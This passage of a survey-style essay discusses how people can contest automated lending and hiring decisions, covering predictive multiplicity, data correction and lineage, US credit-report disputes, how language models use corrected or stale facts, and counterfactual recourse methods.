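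P(error) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

where the probabilities are over the models that the bank's process might have produced. The bound assumes that her record is accurate. With only 20 models, the estimate of 0.35 is itself uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, and on average the method slightly underestimates the true bound.

None of this shows that the refusal is wrong. The 0.35 describes the bank's process, but the applicant is contesting the output of one model, one of the 13 that refuse. If refusal is correct, that model made no mistake. An approved applicant with the same split would face the same bound of 0.35, and the bank would not cancel her loan because of it. If the bank replaced its single model with a vote of all 20, the refused applicant would still lose, 13 to 7.

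If all 20 models are equally credible, a split of 7 to 13 gives the bank no good reason either to refuse or to approve. The better response is to find out more about the applicant, so this evidence seems to belong with the triggering standard. The lack of a good reason to refuse is the argument for reversal, and Freiesleben and colleagues accordingly list predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant it, unless the bank has grounds for considering its chosen model superior.

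Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a system that sends a case to a human expert when a group of models is nearly split or when small changes to the case's learned representation alter the outputs. Using a group instead of a single model substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that nobody reviewed, and sent only moderately more cases to experts.

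They also warn that models can agree and still be wrong. This may be true of the freelance translator. If irregular income and short-term loans are correlated in the lender's data, every model trained on that data may score her lower. All 20 would then refuse her, and the bound would be zero even though the refusal was wrong.

### What would it cost to measure?

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls it generally intractable to list every equally good version of a model, and the large networks that banks now use make this even harder. Training just 20 versions of Revolut's PRAGMA from scratch would mean processing 24 billion events 20 times, which few decision makers would do to handle appeals.

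Some methods need less computation. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) mentions changing the random seed, training on resampled data and slightly changing the weights of a finished network. Another option is dropout, which switches off random parts of a trained network each time it runs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* describes it as needing much less computation than repeated retraining. Developers can also keep the pretrained network and repeat only the fine-tuning, the shorter training for a specific task. The invented lender could refit only the 192 weights that turn the representation into r, which would take almost no computation.

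The methods that need the least computation don't account for the pretraining. Refitting the weights tests how the lender uses the 192 numbers, but a differently pretrained network might have produced different numbers from the same transactions. Low disagreement among the refitted models would therefore be weak reassurance. Frohnapfel and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that simply retraining with varied settings can be enough, perhaps even in an audit. They read the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons. They would give the information to the organisations using the system, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues would give it to the person affected.

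Measurements from language models suggest that the problem is real, though few isolate multiplicity in the strict sense. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) describes models that were fine-tuned from the same language model with slightly different seeds or data and that perform well but give conflicting predictions for the same input. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examined a different kind of arbitrariness by rewriting complaints in various styles and having models choose the remedy. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time, and the instability persisted among rewrites that passed a separate check for factual accuracy.

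*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found a similar pattern in hiring, where the order in which a language model received the same qualifications could change whom it selected. The paper also looked for the cutoff score, out of 100, that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions on applicants. These cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 65 would mean a place on the shortlist with one model and rejection with another. However, the models may differ in accuracy, which could explain some of the disagreement.

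*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical tasks, found that models with greater capacity disagreed with each other less because they were more accurate. If this carries over to lending, a bank that adopts a larger network may make fewer arbitrary decisions, but its decisions may also be harder to interpret.

### How would an applicant find the evidence?

Huang and Grote take the position of a person who suspects an error and has to find it. In one of their cases, employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. A useful counterfactual for him would be that a better test score would have got him an interview. If this is false, he has little to complain of, but if it is true, he still has to show that the score reflected his illness and that the illness was irrelevant to the work. Behm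 had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point, but another applicant with the same score and the same explanation might not have such evidence.

Some counterfactuals, such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview," may be enough by themselves to overturn a decision. But an applicant might find that neither being white nor being a man would have changed the result, while being a white man would have. If there are five characteristics the employer may not use, and each is treated as a yes-or-no change, there are 31 combinations to check. An employer that chooses which explanation to provide can easily pick one that doesn't reveal discrimination.

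Learned representations make it harder to detect discrimination by changing a field and comparing the scores. A network may pick up signs of illness or ethnicity from transaction text even though the lender has no field for either, so an applicant cannot change them directly. She could remove her payments to a pharmacy and see whether the score went up. If it did, she would know that the payments had counted against her, but not why.

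A model can also be accurate overall but wrong about an unusual person, like the vegan patient whose blood disorder leaves him with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%. His diagnosis would be overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense, but to use it he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. The hospital can't easily generate the explanation he needs in advance, because it would have to know where its model fails, and it would presumably have fixed the failures it knew about.

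Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model several times with counterfactuals they choose themselves. Behm could test the personality score in one query and his race in another, and the employer could not steer him towards an explanation like "if you had had a PhD". The number of queries has to be limited, partly because the answers can expose the model and other people's data. A person with five queries could test the most likely suspicions first or spread the queries over different kinds of information.

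People may not know what to suspect, though. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker with legal, statistical and practical knowledge could do the same in a dispute over a decision. Research with people who already do similar work gives the idea some support. *Humans in the Contestability Loop*, which developed interfaces for social counsellors helping clients to contest administrative decisions, found that the counsellors prioritised information about procedure and tools for exploring a model's predictions. They also wanted short explanations that took account of how clients might feel when reading them.

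### Unjust standards and unwilling banks

A decision can meet the bank's standards and still be unjust. If personality scores predict how long people stay in a job, an employer that cares only about retention can reject Behm and be epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, and that data shaped by discrimination make epistemic correctness a doubtful standard, but they leave those grounds to the literature on fairness. Huang and Grote can address Behm's case more directly, because they hold that a counterfactual gives grounds for a challenge when the feature is inadmissible under the law or other relevant norms, whatever the employer prefers.

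Neither account gives an individual refused applicant much basis for challenging the threshold itself. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that citizens cannot be expected to abide by algorithms whose standards they might reasonably reject. That argument would cover a bank that refuses anyone with less than a 99% chance of repaying. Huang and Grote would treat a complaint about the bank's threshold as a question about whether the whole system is justified. Thresholds should probably be argued about on behalf of everyone they affect, but that may not help a person who loses her home in the meantime. The decision maker's own standards are best regarded as a minimum, because it cannot reject them without contradicting itself.

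Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to lend to anyone who will repay, so the bank and an applicant who would repay both want a correct decision. For a single small loan, though, reviewing the refusal might cost the bank more than the loan would earn. The bank also controls much of the evidence. It could build its 20 models with such similar settings that they rarely disagree, or answer what-if queries only for fields that it considers safe. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random, without regard to the individual's features, but they leave open who should provide the evidence when the parties are adversaries and who should mediate between them.

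Huang and Grote expect an adversary from the outset, and letting the applicant choose the queries reduces the bank's control. The case worker is a weaker safeguard. A case worker employed by the bank would know the model well but have reasons to discourage complaints, while an independent one would need access that the bank might resist giving. Someone would also have to pay, and Huang and Grote do not settle how much cost is tolerable. They concede that knowledge of a model may mostly benefit people already well placed to exploit it.

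### Norms written in advance

Henin and Le Métayer's *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021) instead lets people contest a decision by referring to explicit norms. Its interactive system, Algocate, generates evidence for and against the decision. A lender's norms might include "approve applicants with three years of steady income and no missed payments" and "refuse applicants who depend on short-term loans". The translator could cite the first norm, and the lender would have to show that the second applied to her and outweighed the first.

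Explicit norms help with both objections. People outside the bank can read an unjust norm and campaign against it, and an unwilling bank has less room to invent a new reason after the fact. But explicit norms take a great deal of work beforehand. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the framework is hard to put into practice because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. Their own approach requires only a target, such as repayment, and a threshold.

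Lenders turned to learned representations partly because nobody could write down all the patterns that matter, so a complete set of norms for r is unlikely. A partial set might still be useful. It would only need to cover which facts about a person should count for or against a loan, not how the network works. Muralidharan and Savulescu, writing about AI ethics guidelines, likewise argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves contestability better than access to an algorithm's inner workings. A lender that took this argument seriously would have to defend −0.3 as the right figure for a translator who has never taken a short-term loan. It could cite the term's accuracy on past customers, but she is arguing that she is an exception, not disputing that accuracy.

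## How does a corrected fact reach the decision?

The lender's file still includes the applicant's paid-off car loan. Correcting her debt from 1.5 to 0.5 would lift her score from 0.2 to 1.0 and turn the refusal into an approval. Freiesleben and colleagues count such an error among the grounds for reversing a decision, but the corrected figure still has to reach the formula. For that, four things must be true:

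1. She can see the record. The lender has to tell her which debt figure it used, or she has to ask for her file.
2. The source accepts the correction. The lender probably bought the figure from a credit bureau, which got it from the car-finance company. If only the lender changes it, the bureau's next update may bring the old figure back.
3. Copies and derived figures change too. A stored debt-to-income ratio stays at 0.5 until someone recomputes it as 0.17.
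4. Someone runs the decision again, on the version of the model that refused her.

The outcome can depend on which version of the model the lender reruns. Suppose the lender has refitted its formula since the refusal, raising the weight on debt from 0.8 to 0.9. With the correct debt, the new formula gives her 1.5 − 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.95, and she fails again. The old formula would have approved her. The lender could argue that the new formula is more accurate, but it presumably isn't using it to reconsider the loans it granted in the week it refused her. To rerun the old formula, the lender must have kept the weights, the network and her inputs. According to the Colorado General Assembly, the state's new act requires decision makers to keep the records they need to show compliance for at least three years. It is unclear whether those records include everything needed to repeat a single refusal.

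### Disputes over US credit reports

American credit reporting probably has the oldest large system for correcting data that others use to make decisions about people. Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records from lenders and sell reports on borrowers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to dispute errors.

In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission had a nationally representative sample of consumers check their credit reports and dispute any mistakes that might matter. The law firm Hunton gives the counts behind the study's percentages.

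| Result | People | Share of the 1,001 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26.2% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 20.6% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 12.9% |
| Change large enough that it might affect access to credit or its terms | 52 | 5.2% |

Almost four in five people who reported an error got a report changed, but more than a third of those corrections did not change the score. PERC (2017), a research group that did a similar study, concluded that errors are fairly common but rarely change scores by much. That fits the table, though 5% of American borrowers is millions of people.

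Disputes outside the study probably go less well. A study associate helped participants find the errors, and the researchers obtained new scores for them, but most people have to go back to the lender themselves. The FTC later surveyed 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Thirty-seven now accepted the original information, and 84 still thought some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. Deleted negative information came back in two cases, or about 1% of the people whose reports the bureaus had corrected.

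Newer federal figures count complaints instead of errors. People who can't resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to companies and publishes data on the responses. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts 3.9 million complaints about the three bureaus in the eighteen months to June 2025, and reports an increase of almost 3,000% since January 2020. For all of 2025, Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) gives about 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting of all kinds. These figures cannot give an error rate, because one person can complain about several companies in a single session, and credit-repair firms send many complaints of doubtful merit.

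The complaints show that consumers and credit bureaus often disagree about whether a dispute took place. About 90% of consumers who complained said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate was at least as high as the consumers' own. By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking an average of more than 50 of the 60 days allowed to respond, and some of their replies were nearly identical to a text they had sent more than 1,000 times.

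Complaints to credit bureaus seem to succeed more often when the bureaus are supervised. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that Experian had resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. During 2025 the CFPB's new leadership froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions. Equifax, which had accepted a consent order with continuing oversight just before the leadership changed, showed no similar decline. The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion adds that it now handles poorly documented third-party complaints elsewhere. But a rise in illegitimate complaints would presumably have lowered Equifax's rate as well.

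ProPublica also followed Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose reports included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. She wrote again and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager that cleared her. TransUnion sent a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued in January 2026. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million items. If they had handled every item by hand over 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about half a minute for each. The company says it has since added staff.

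Courts let credit bureaus turn away a dispute by calling it "legal" or by arguing that the mistake is not objectively verifiable, according to *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) by NCLC, a consumer-law group. A bureau can easily present a dispute over who owes a divorced couple's debt as a legal question. An error in something a network inferred from bank transactions would be even harder to verify.

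### Following a fact to everything computed from it

A lender that accepts a correction has to find everything it computed from the old value. The record of what came from what is known as lineage. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, defines it for messages in a chatbot's history, and the definition works equally well for a lender's files:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ that the system produced with m as an input

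The set for the wrong debt figure contains the figure itself, the debt-to-income ratio, the score and the refusal. If the lender also used the score to cut her credit card limit, the set contains that cut too. The lender can find all of these only if its software logged each link at the time.

It also helps to add a new version of a value and keep the old one. The applicant's debt record might look like this:

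| Version | Debt | True since | Recorded on | Source | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 January | 10 January | Credit bureau | Refusal, 3 September |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20 April | 25 September | Letter from the car-finance company | Rerun, 26 September |

The "true since" column shows that she had repaid the loan before the lender refused her. If the lender had overwritten 1.5 with 0.5 in September, nobody could tell her apart from an applicant who repaid after the refusal and has nothing to contest. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) also warns against overwriting when the history is itself the record, as with contested claims about a person. If the software has mistakenly merged two different facts, overwriting also makes the error impossible to undo.

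### Facts that have no field

Lineage is most useful when the wrong fact is stored separately, which is often not the case in free text or a photograph. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later deletes that message and the reply repeating it. Anyone who reads the two later replies that remain can still work out where the user lives.

Information theory explains why. Let A be the attribute, S the deleted sentence and R the rest of the text, and let I measure how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

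I(A; S, R) = I(A; R) + I(A; S | R)

Deleting a sentence removes only the information it adds to the rest of the text. Suppose one customer in ten has some illness, and a customer deletes the sentence that names it but leaves two clues in the text. If each clue is six times as common among people with the illness as among people without it, and the clues are independent, the odds that the customer has the illness go from 1:9 to 36:9, so the probability is still 80%. A learned representation draws on all of the text at once, so it can still encode the illness after the sentence is deleted.

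People who edit their own text to hide a fact have to find the clue that reveals it. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants rewrote texts to stop a language model from inferring things about the writer. One participant hid the writer's level of education by removing the word "MBA". Another removed "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which failed to hide it. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) cites research that recovers personal attributes from indirect clues in images, so cropping one object out of a photograph may not be enough to hide an attribute either.

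Deleting more text to remove a fact also does more damage to the information that should stay. Ohrimenko tested this on records of 20 invented people by removing every message that resembled the deletion request. At one setting, the chatbot still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts correctly, and its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. A more aggressive setting left almost nothing of the deleted facts but reduced accuracy on the rest to about 26%. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a test with 514 documents, where more advanced models could remove more of the sensitive information but still struggled to preserve the harmless content.

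Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, uses lineage instead, deleting a message along with every reply that the chatbot generated with that message in its context. In a test on 100 invented people, DeLLM answered 2.5% of questions about deleted facts correctly, compared with 96–98.5% for a chatbot with ordinary memory that the user had only asked to forget them. Accuracy on the remaining facts stayed at 100%. But DeLLM cannot connect two things that the user wrote independently, such as "I live in Paris" and a remark about running beside the Seine.

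The freelance translator's records are accurate, so deletion is the wrong remedy for her too. She needs to add a fact, which is possible only if the system has a place to record it.

### Stores outside the weights

A retrieval store is a database outside the model's weights that the model reads when it answers. An operator can edit an entry without retraining the model. If a lender used a language model to assess applications, the lender could store a note that the monthly transfer is a client's retainer, and the model would read it alongside the transactions. Chat assistants store information about their users in much the same way.

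Deleting a fact from such a memory may not stop the system from using it. Ohrimenko removed a fact from Copilot's "Saved memories" and asked Copilot to forget it, but the fact remained in the chat history and Copilot later used it. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again after being asked to forget it, and information from deleted Gemini prompts remained in its replies. The companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which tests the memories of AI agents, treats a fact as unsupported only once every record that supports it is gone.

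If the old version of a fact stays beside the new one, the model may use the old one. Murshed tested this with real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions. Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same top result for every question, which was the current fact 98.9% of the time. One store also returned outdated versions further down. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, answered 32.7% of questions correctly with that store and 98.3% with the other. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, the model scored 98.3% with both. A lender can therefore keep the full history of a debt, provided it gives the model the dates.

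Some models still use an outdated fact when told that a newer one replaces it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements numbered in order, including the current fact, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. When the researchers replaced an irrelevant statement with the outdated fact, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model chose the outdated value. Many of those values matched real-world knowledge while the updates contradicted it, so the models' training may account for some of the errors. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend retiring superseded facts or marking them as inactive.

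Marking outdated facts as invalid works only if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, a memory system that Murshed tested, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search did not use the marks. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the share of questions for which the current fact ranked first rose from 34.7% to 83.3%. Another method, ERASE, rewrites or deletes old entries as new ones arrive. When it used a small model, it also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new entry did not mention.

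The wording of a correction also affects whether a model uses it. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, placed a one-sentence correction beside a long, outdated text and asked Llama-3.1-8B questions that required combining two facts. The model used the correction about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time when 511 other updates surrounded it. When a lone correction repeated the question it answered, the model used it more than nine times in ten. The model used false corrections almost as often when they repeated the question. An applicant who adds a statement to her file won't know which question the lender will put to its model, so the lender should rewrite the underlying entry rather than rely on her statement.

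Even a model that accepts a correction may not apply it to related facts. In Chao, Bai and colleagues' *STALE* (2026), a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes, even though the user never connected the two facts. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model tested got 55.2% of answers right. Lineage would help only if someone had recorded that the commute depends on the leg.

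### When a correction contradicts training

A language model also stores facts in its weights, and a corrected document may contradict them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how often five models follow the document. The main test used 450 facts, mostly about films and books. Each document was one confidently worded sentence that gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as a different director's name. In one condition, the model was given only the document and the question, and in another it had already given its own answer. A further test with 100 facts told the model which source to trust. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document.

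| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

A decision maker should give the model the corrected record before it produces a decision, and tell it to rely on that record. These figures came from documents that were all false, so someone must also check what goes into the store.

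After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's answer for 95% of obscure facts but only 72% of famous ones. This should help ordinary applicants, because a model has probably learned little or nothing about them. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models are least likely to switch answers on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predict resistance better than fame does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts, whereas applicants' debts, jobs and addresses often change.

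Models may also fail to apply a correction that seems implausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage, which sometimes contradicted what the model had learned. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its training. The implausible passages were extreme (one attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party), which may explain why Jeripity Venkata got a 100% result with ordinary-sounding sentences under a similar instruction. But a true correction can also sound unlikely, like the diagnosis of the vegan patient who has too much iron. *CoRect* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in which a network's early layers reflect the retrieved text, but deeper layers can then pull the answer back towards what the model learned in training.

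In these experiments, one stated fact conflicts with another. The translator instead faces a pattern about people with irregular incomes, which may be harder to override with a stored sentence.

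## How does recourse work, and does following it bring the promised result?

If the applicant does owe €15,000, the lender has nothing to correct in her record, and she may want to know what would get her the loan next time. Her score is 0.2 and she needs 1.0. With everything else unchanged, she could make up the missing 0.8 by earning €16,000 more (0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6), repaying €10,000 of debt (0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0), or staying in her job for another four years.

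A person can do these sums by hand for a one-line formula, but a network with thousands of weights requires software to search for the answer. The result depends on how the search measures the size of a change and on the assumptions about her life built into it.

### The nearest record that gets approved

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that works like training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data:

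min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model's score and y′ is the target score, in this case 1.0. The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The software raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the altered record's score is close enough to the target.

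For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a customer and the middle customer on feature k. Adding up absolute differences tends to give answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to explain.

Suppose the deviation is €10,000 for income and €5,000 for debt, and the search may change only those two. The raise has a distance of 1.6 and the repayment a distance of 2.0, so the search returns the raise. If debts varied as widely as incomes, the repayment would have a distance of 1.0, and the search would return it instead. The applicant's advice therefore depends on how much other customers' finances vary, which may have little to do with what she would find easier.

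The search can also return impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, coded as 0 or 1. The search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1 but still measured distance in raw units, it returned an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling the distance fixed the grades. For the Black students, though, the nearest counterfactual still included being white, which is evidence of bias in the network but not something the students could act on.

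### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to actions that the person could take:

min cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The vector a lists the change to each feature, +1 stands for approval, and A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with record x. This set excludes changes to age, allows a person to gain a PhD but not lose one, and limits changes in the number of credit cards to whole numbers.

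For a linear model, the software solves this as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. It lists the allowed changes to each feature and gives each change a variable that is 1 if the change is chosen and 0 if not. At most one change per feature may be chosen, and the chosen changes, multiplied by the model's weights, must together close the gap to the threshold. If the lender allows repayments in steps of €5,000 and raises in steps of €4,000, the applicant could repay €5,000 and earn €8,000 more, each of which adds 0.4 to the score.

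In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest combination of changes or prove that none existed. Running it repeatedly and ruling out each combination of features it finds produces a list of alternatives, which they call a flipset. The applicant can then choose the change that suits her, so the lender doesn't have to guess.

The proof is just as useful as the list, because it identifies people with no way to get approved. Ustun and colleagues looked for such people in data on 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained a model with nine settings of a penalty on using many features. The setting hardly affected the error rate on new data, but everyone had recourse when the penalty was small, and some people had none when it was larger. Among those who still had recourse, the median person had to move by at least 39 percentiles on some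 feature, up from 20.

They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults could give people who had defaulted recourse, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to notice that they lacked it.

In another dataset, leaving everyone under 35 out of the training data raised the median cost of recourse for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66, even with thresholds adjusted so that both models approved the same share of people.

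A lender can also offer recourse that is unrealistic in practice. If the invented lender took off two points for any past default, an applicant with the same finances and one old default would score −1.8 and need another €56,000 a year. Since income has no upper limit, the lender could truthfully claim that she has recourse. Ustun and colleagues' audit would count this as recourse but also show how difficult it would be to achieve.

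Their proof works only for linear models. For other models, they suggest fitting a linear approximation around the person, which may find an action that would change the decision but cannot show that none exists. A lender using a neural network therefore has no comparable way to count the rejected applicants who could do nothing to get approved.

### When one change brings another

Both searches assume that a person can change one feature without affecting the rest, which is rarely true of income and debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a man who earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank, and needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings to get a loan. If he saves 30% of his salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to his savings, and the two increases together are enough to get the loan.

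Their version of the search looks for the cheapest set of actions, A, taking the consequences into account:

min cost(A; x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here h is the decision, and F is a set of equations for how each feature arises from the others and from a person's background circumstances. F⁻¹ computes those circumstances from her record, and F_A is F after she has acted. As in Ustun and colleagues' method, the actions must be feasible, and the resulting record must be plausible.

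Suppose each extra €10,000 of income also cuts the applicant's debt by €2,500, so that debt = u − 0.25 × income, where u stands for everything else that affects her borrowing. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out her circumstances. Her debt is 1.5 and her income 3.0, so u = 2.25.
2. Apply the action. Her income becomes 3.0 + δ.
3. Predict the rest. Her debt becomes 1.5 − 0.25δ and her score 0.2 + 0.5δ + 0.2δ.

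The score reaches 1.0 when δ is about 1.143, so a raise of about €11,430 is enough, which is €4,570 less than the lender told her she needed. On a set of German credit records, Karimi and colleagues found that advice that ignored causal links between features required 39% more effort on average from 50 refused people when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. They assumed the causal links among four features and fitted linear equations to them, so the figures depend on those assumptions.

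Links between features can also make recourse harder. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) give an example in which people who earn more also spend more. If each extra €10,000 of income led the applicant to borrow another €2,500, she would need a raise of about €26,700. If it led her to borrow €6,250 instead, the new debt would cancel the benefit of any raise.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without these equations because someone would have to know them. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and that a person checking her record for mistakes doesn't need one. The last point seems right, since a clerk can mistype a debt without affecting the income field. The argument is weaker when an applicant is about to reorganise her finances based on the answer.

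### Time passes before she reapplies

Karimi and colleagues also treat the applicant as the same person in the same circumstances when she comes back, with only her action and its consequences added. Plečko and colleagues change this. They divide her background circumstances into a fixed part, such as ability, and a variable part, such as stress or sleep, which takes new values before the second decision. Advice should then meet a condition on probability:

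P(approval after action r | her present record) ≥ t

In their example, a student skipped office hours, scored 0 in an exam and needs 1 to pass. Attending office hours adds exactly 1 point, so under the older account she is certain to pass the resit if she attends. But her score also depends on ability, which carries over to the resit, and on sleep and stress, which do not. With the example's weights, her resit score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, and her chance of passing is one half.

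The smallest change that would reverse a decision always leaves a person exactly on the threshold, where any slight worsening of their circumstances means rejection. Suppose the applicant's debt on the day she reapplies varies around the predicted figure with a standard deviation of €2,000. If the lender tells her only the minimum raise she needs, €11,430, and she gets exactly that, she has an even chance of approval. For a 90% chance, she needs a raise of about €14,400.

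Even a careful lender may be unable to work out how likely a person's action is to succeed. Plečko and colleagues construct two sets of equations that fit the same population statistics and predict the same results for any experiment on the population, but give different predictions about whether a particular person's action will succeed. Records of the same people before and after they act can help. A lender that gives advice could collect these records, although Plečko and colleagues had to simulate theirs.

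### Text and images

The same searches work poorly on photographs and free text. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change that makes a classifier relabel an image is an adversarial perturbation, a term from security research, and people can barely see it. Many tiny changes can add up in high-dimensional inputs. If a score sums 150,000 pixel values with weights of about 0.01, shifting each value by 0.001 in the right direction moves the score by 1.5. The altered image satisfies the formula but gives people nothing to act on. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for such data.

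Changes to text are visible because text comes in whole words, but they can still be meaningless. The earlier applicant, whose named facts add up to 1.2 and whom the lender refuses because r is −0.3, needs only 0.1 more. The smallest sufficient edit to her transaction text might be to abbreviate a shop's name differently.

Searching the learned representation directly is simple and even less helpful. Since r = w·z, the shortest move that raises r by Δ is

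z′ = z + Δw / ‖w‖²

The lender can compute this immediately. But there may be no bank history that produces z′, and even if there is one, the formula doesn't give it.

One repair is to bring in a generative model, a network that has learned to turn a short code c into a realistic image or record g(c). The search then moves through the codes (the model's latent space) and not through the pixels or words:

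min over c′: λ(f(g(c′)) − y′)² + d(c, c′)

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) lists guidance from generative models among the ways to keep counterfactuals realistic. With this guidance, an image should look like a photograph and a transaction history should look like a real bank account, but the history may not fit the circumstances of the person who receives it. A freelance translator, for example, could receive a realistic history that includes a monthly salary, which amounts to advice to stop freelancing. A single change to the generative model's latent code may also alter several features of the history at once, leaving her to guess which ones affected the decision.

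When language models decide from free text, the meaningless changes can be easy for anyone to understand, such as the reordered qualifications in *Can AI Judge You?* or the restyled complaints in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. An employer could truthfully tell an applicant, "If you had listed your degree first, we would have interviewed you." She could easily move her degree to the top, but that would not make her better at the job, and the explanation would give her better grounds to complain than to reapply.

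### Will the lender still honour the advice?

Suppose the applicant follows the lender's advice, repays €10,000 out of an inheritance and reapplies the next month. Her score is now 1.0, which would have been enough when the lender gave the advice. But the lender has since had more defaults and raised its threshold to 1.2, so it refuses her again. She would have had to repay €12,500 to meet the new threshold.

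Recourse recommendations can also become invalid without anyone deliberately raising a threshold, because of predictive multiplicity. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which retraining a model, even on the same data, invalidated earlier recommendations.

ElliCE, Turbal and colleagues' method, looks for advice that survives a change to any of a large set of near-equivalent models. For a linear model, it solves

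min ‖x′ − x‖² subject to θ·x′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

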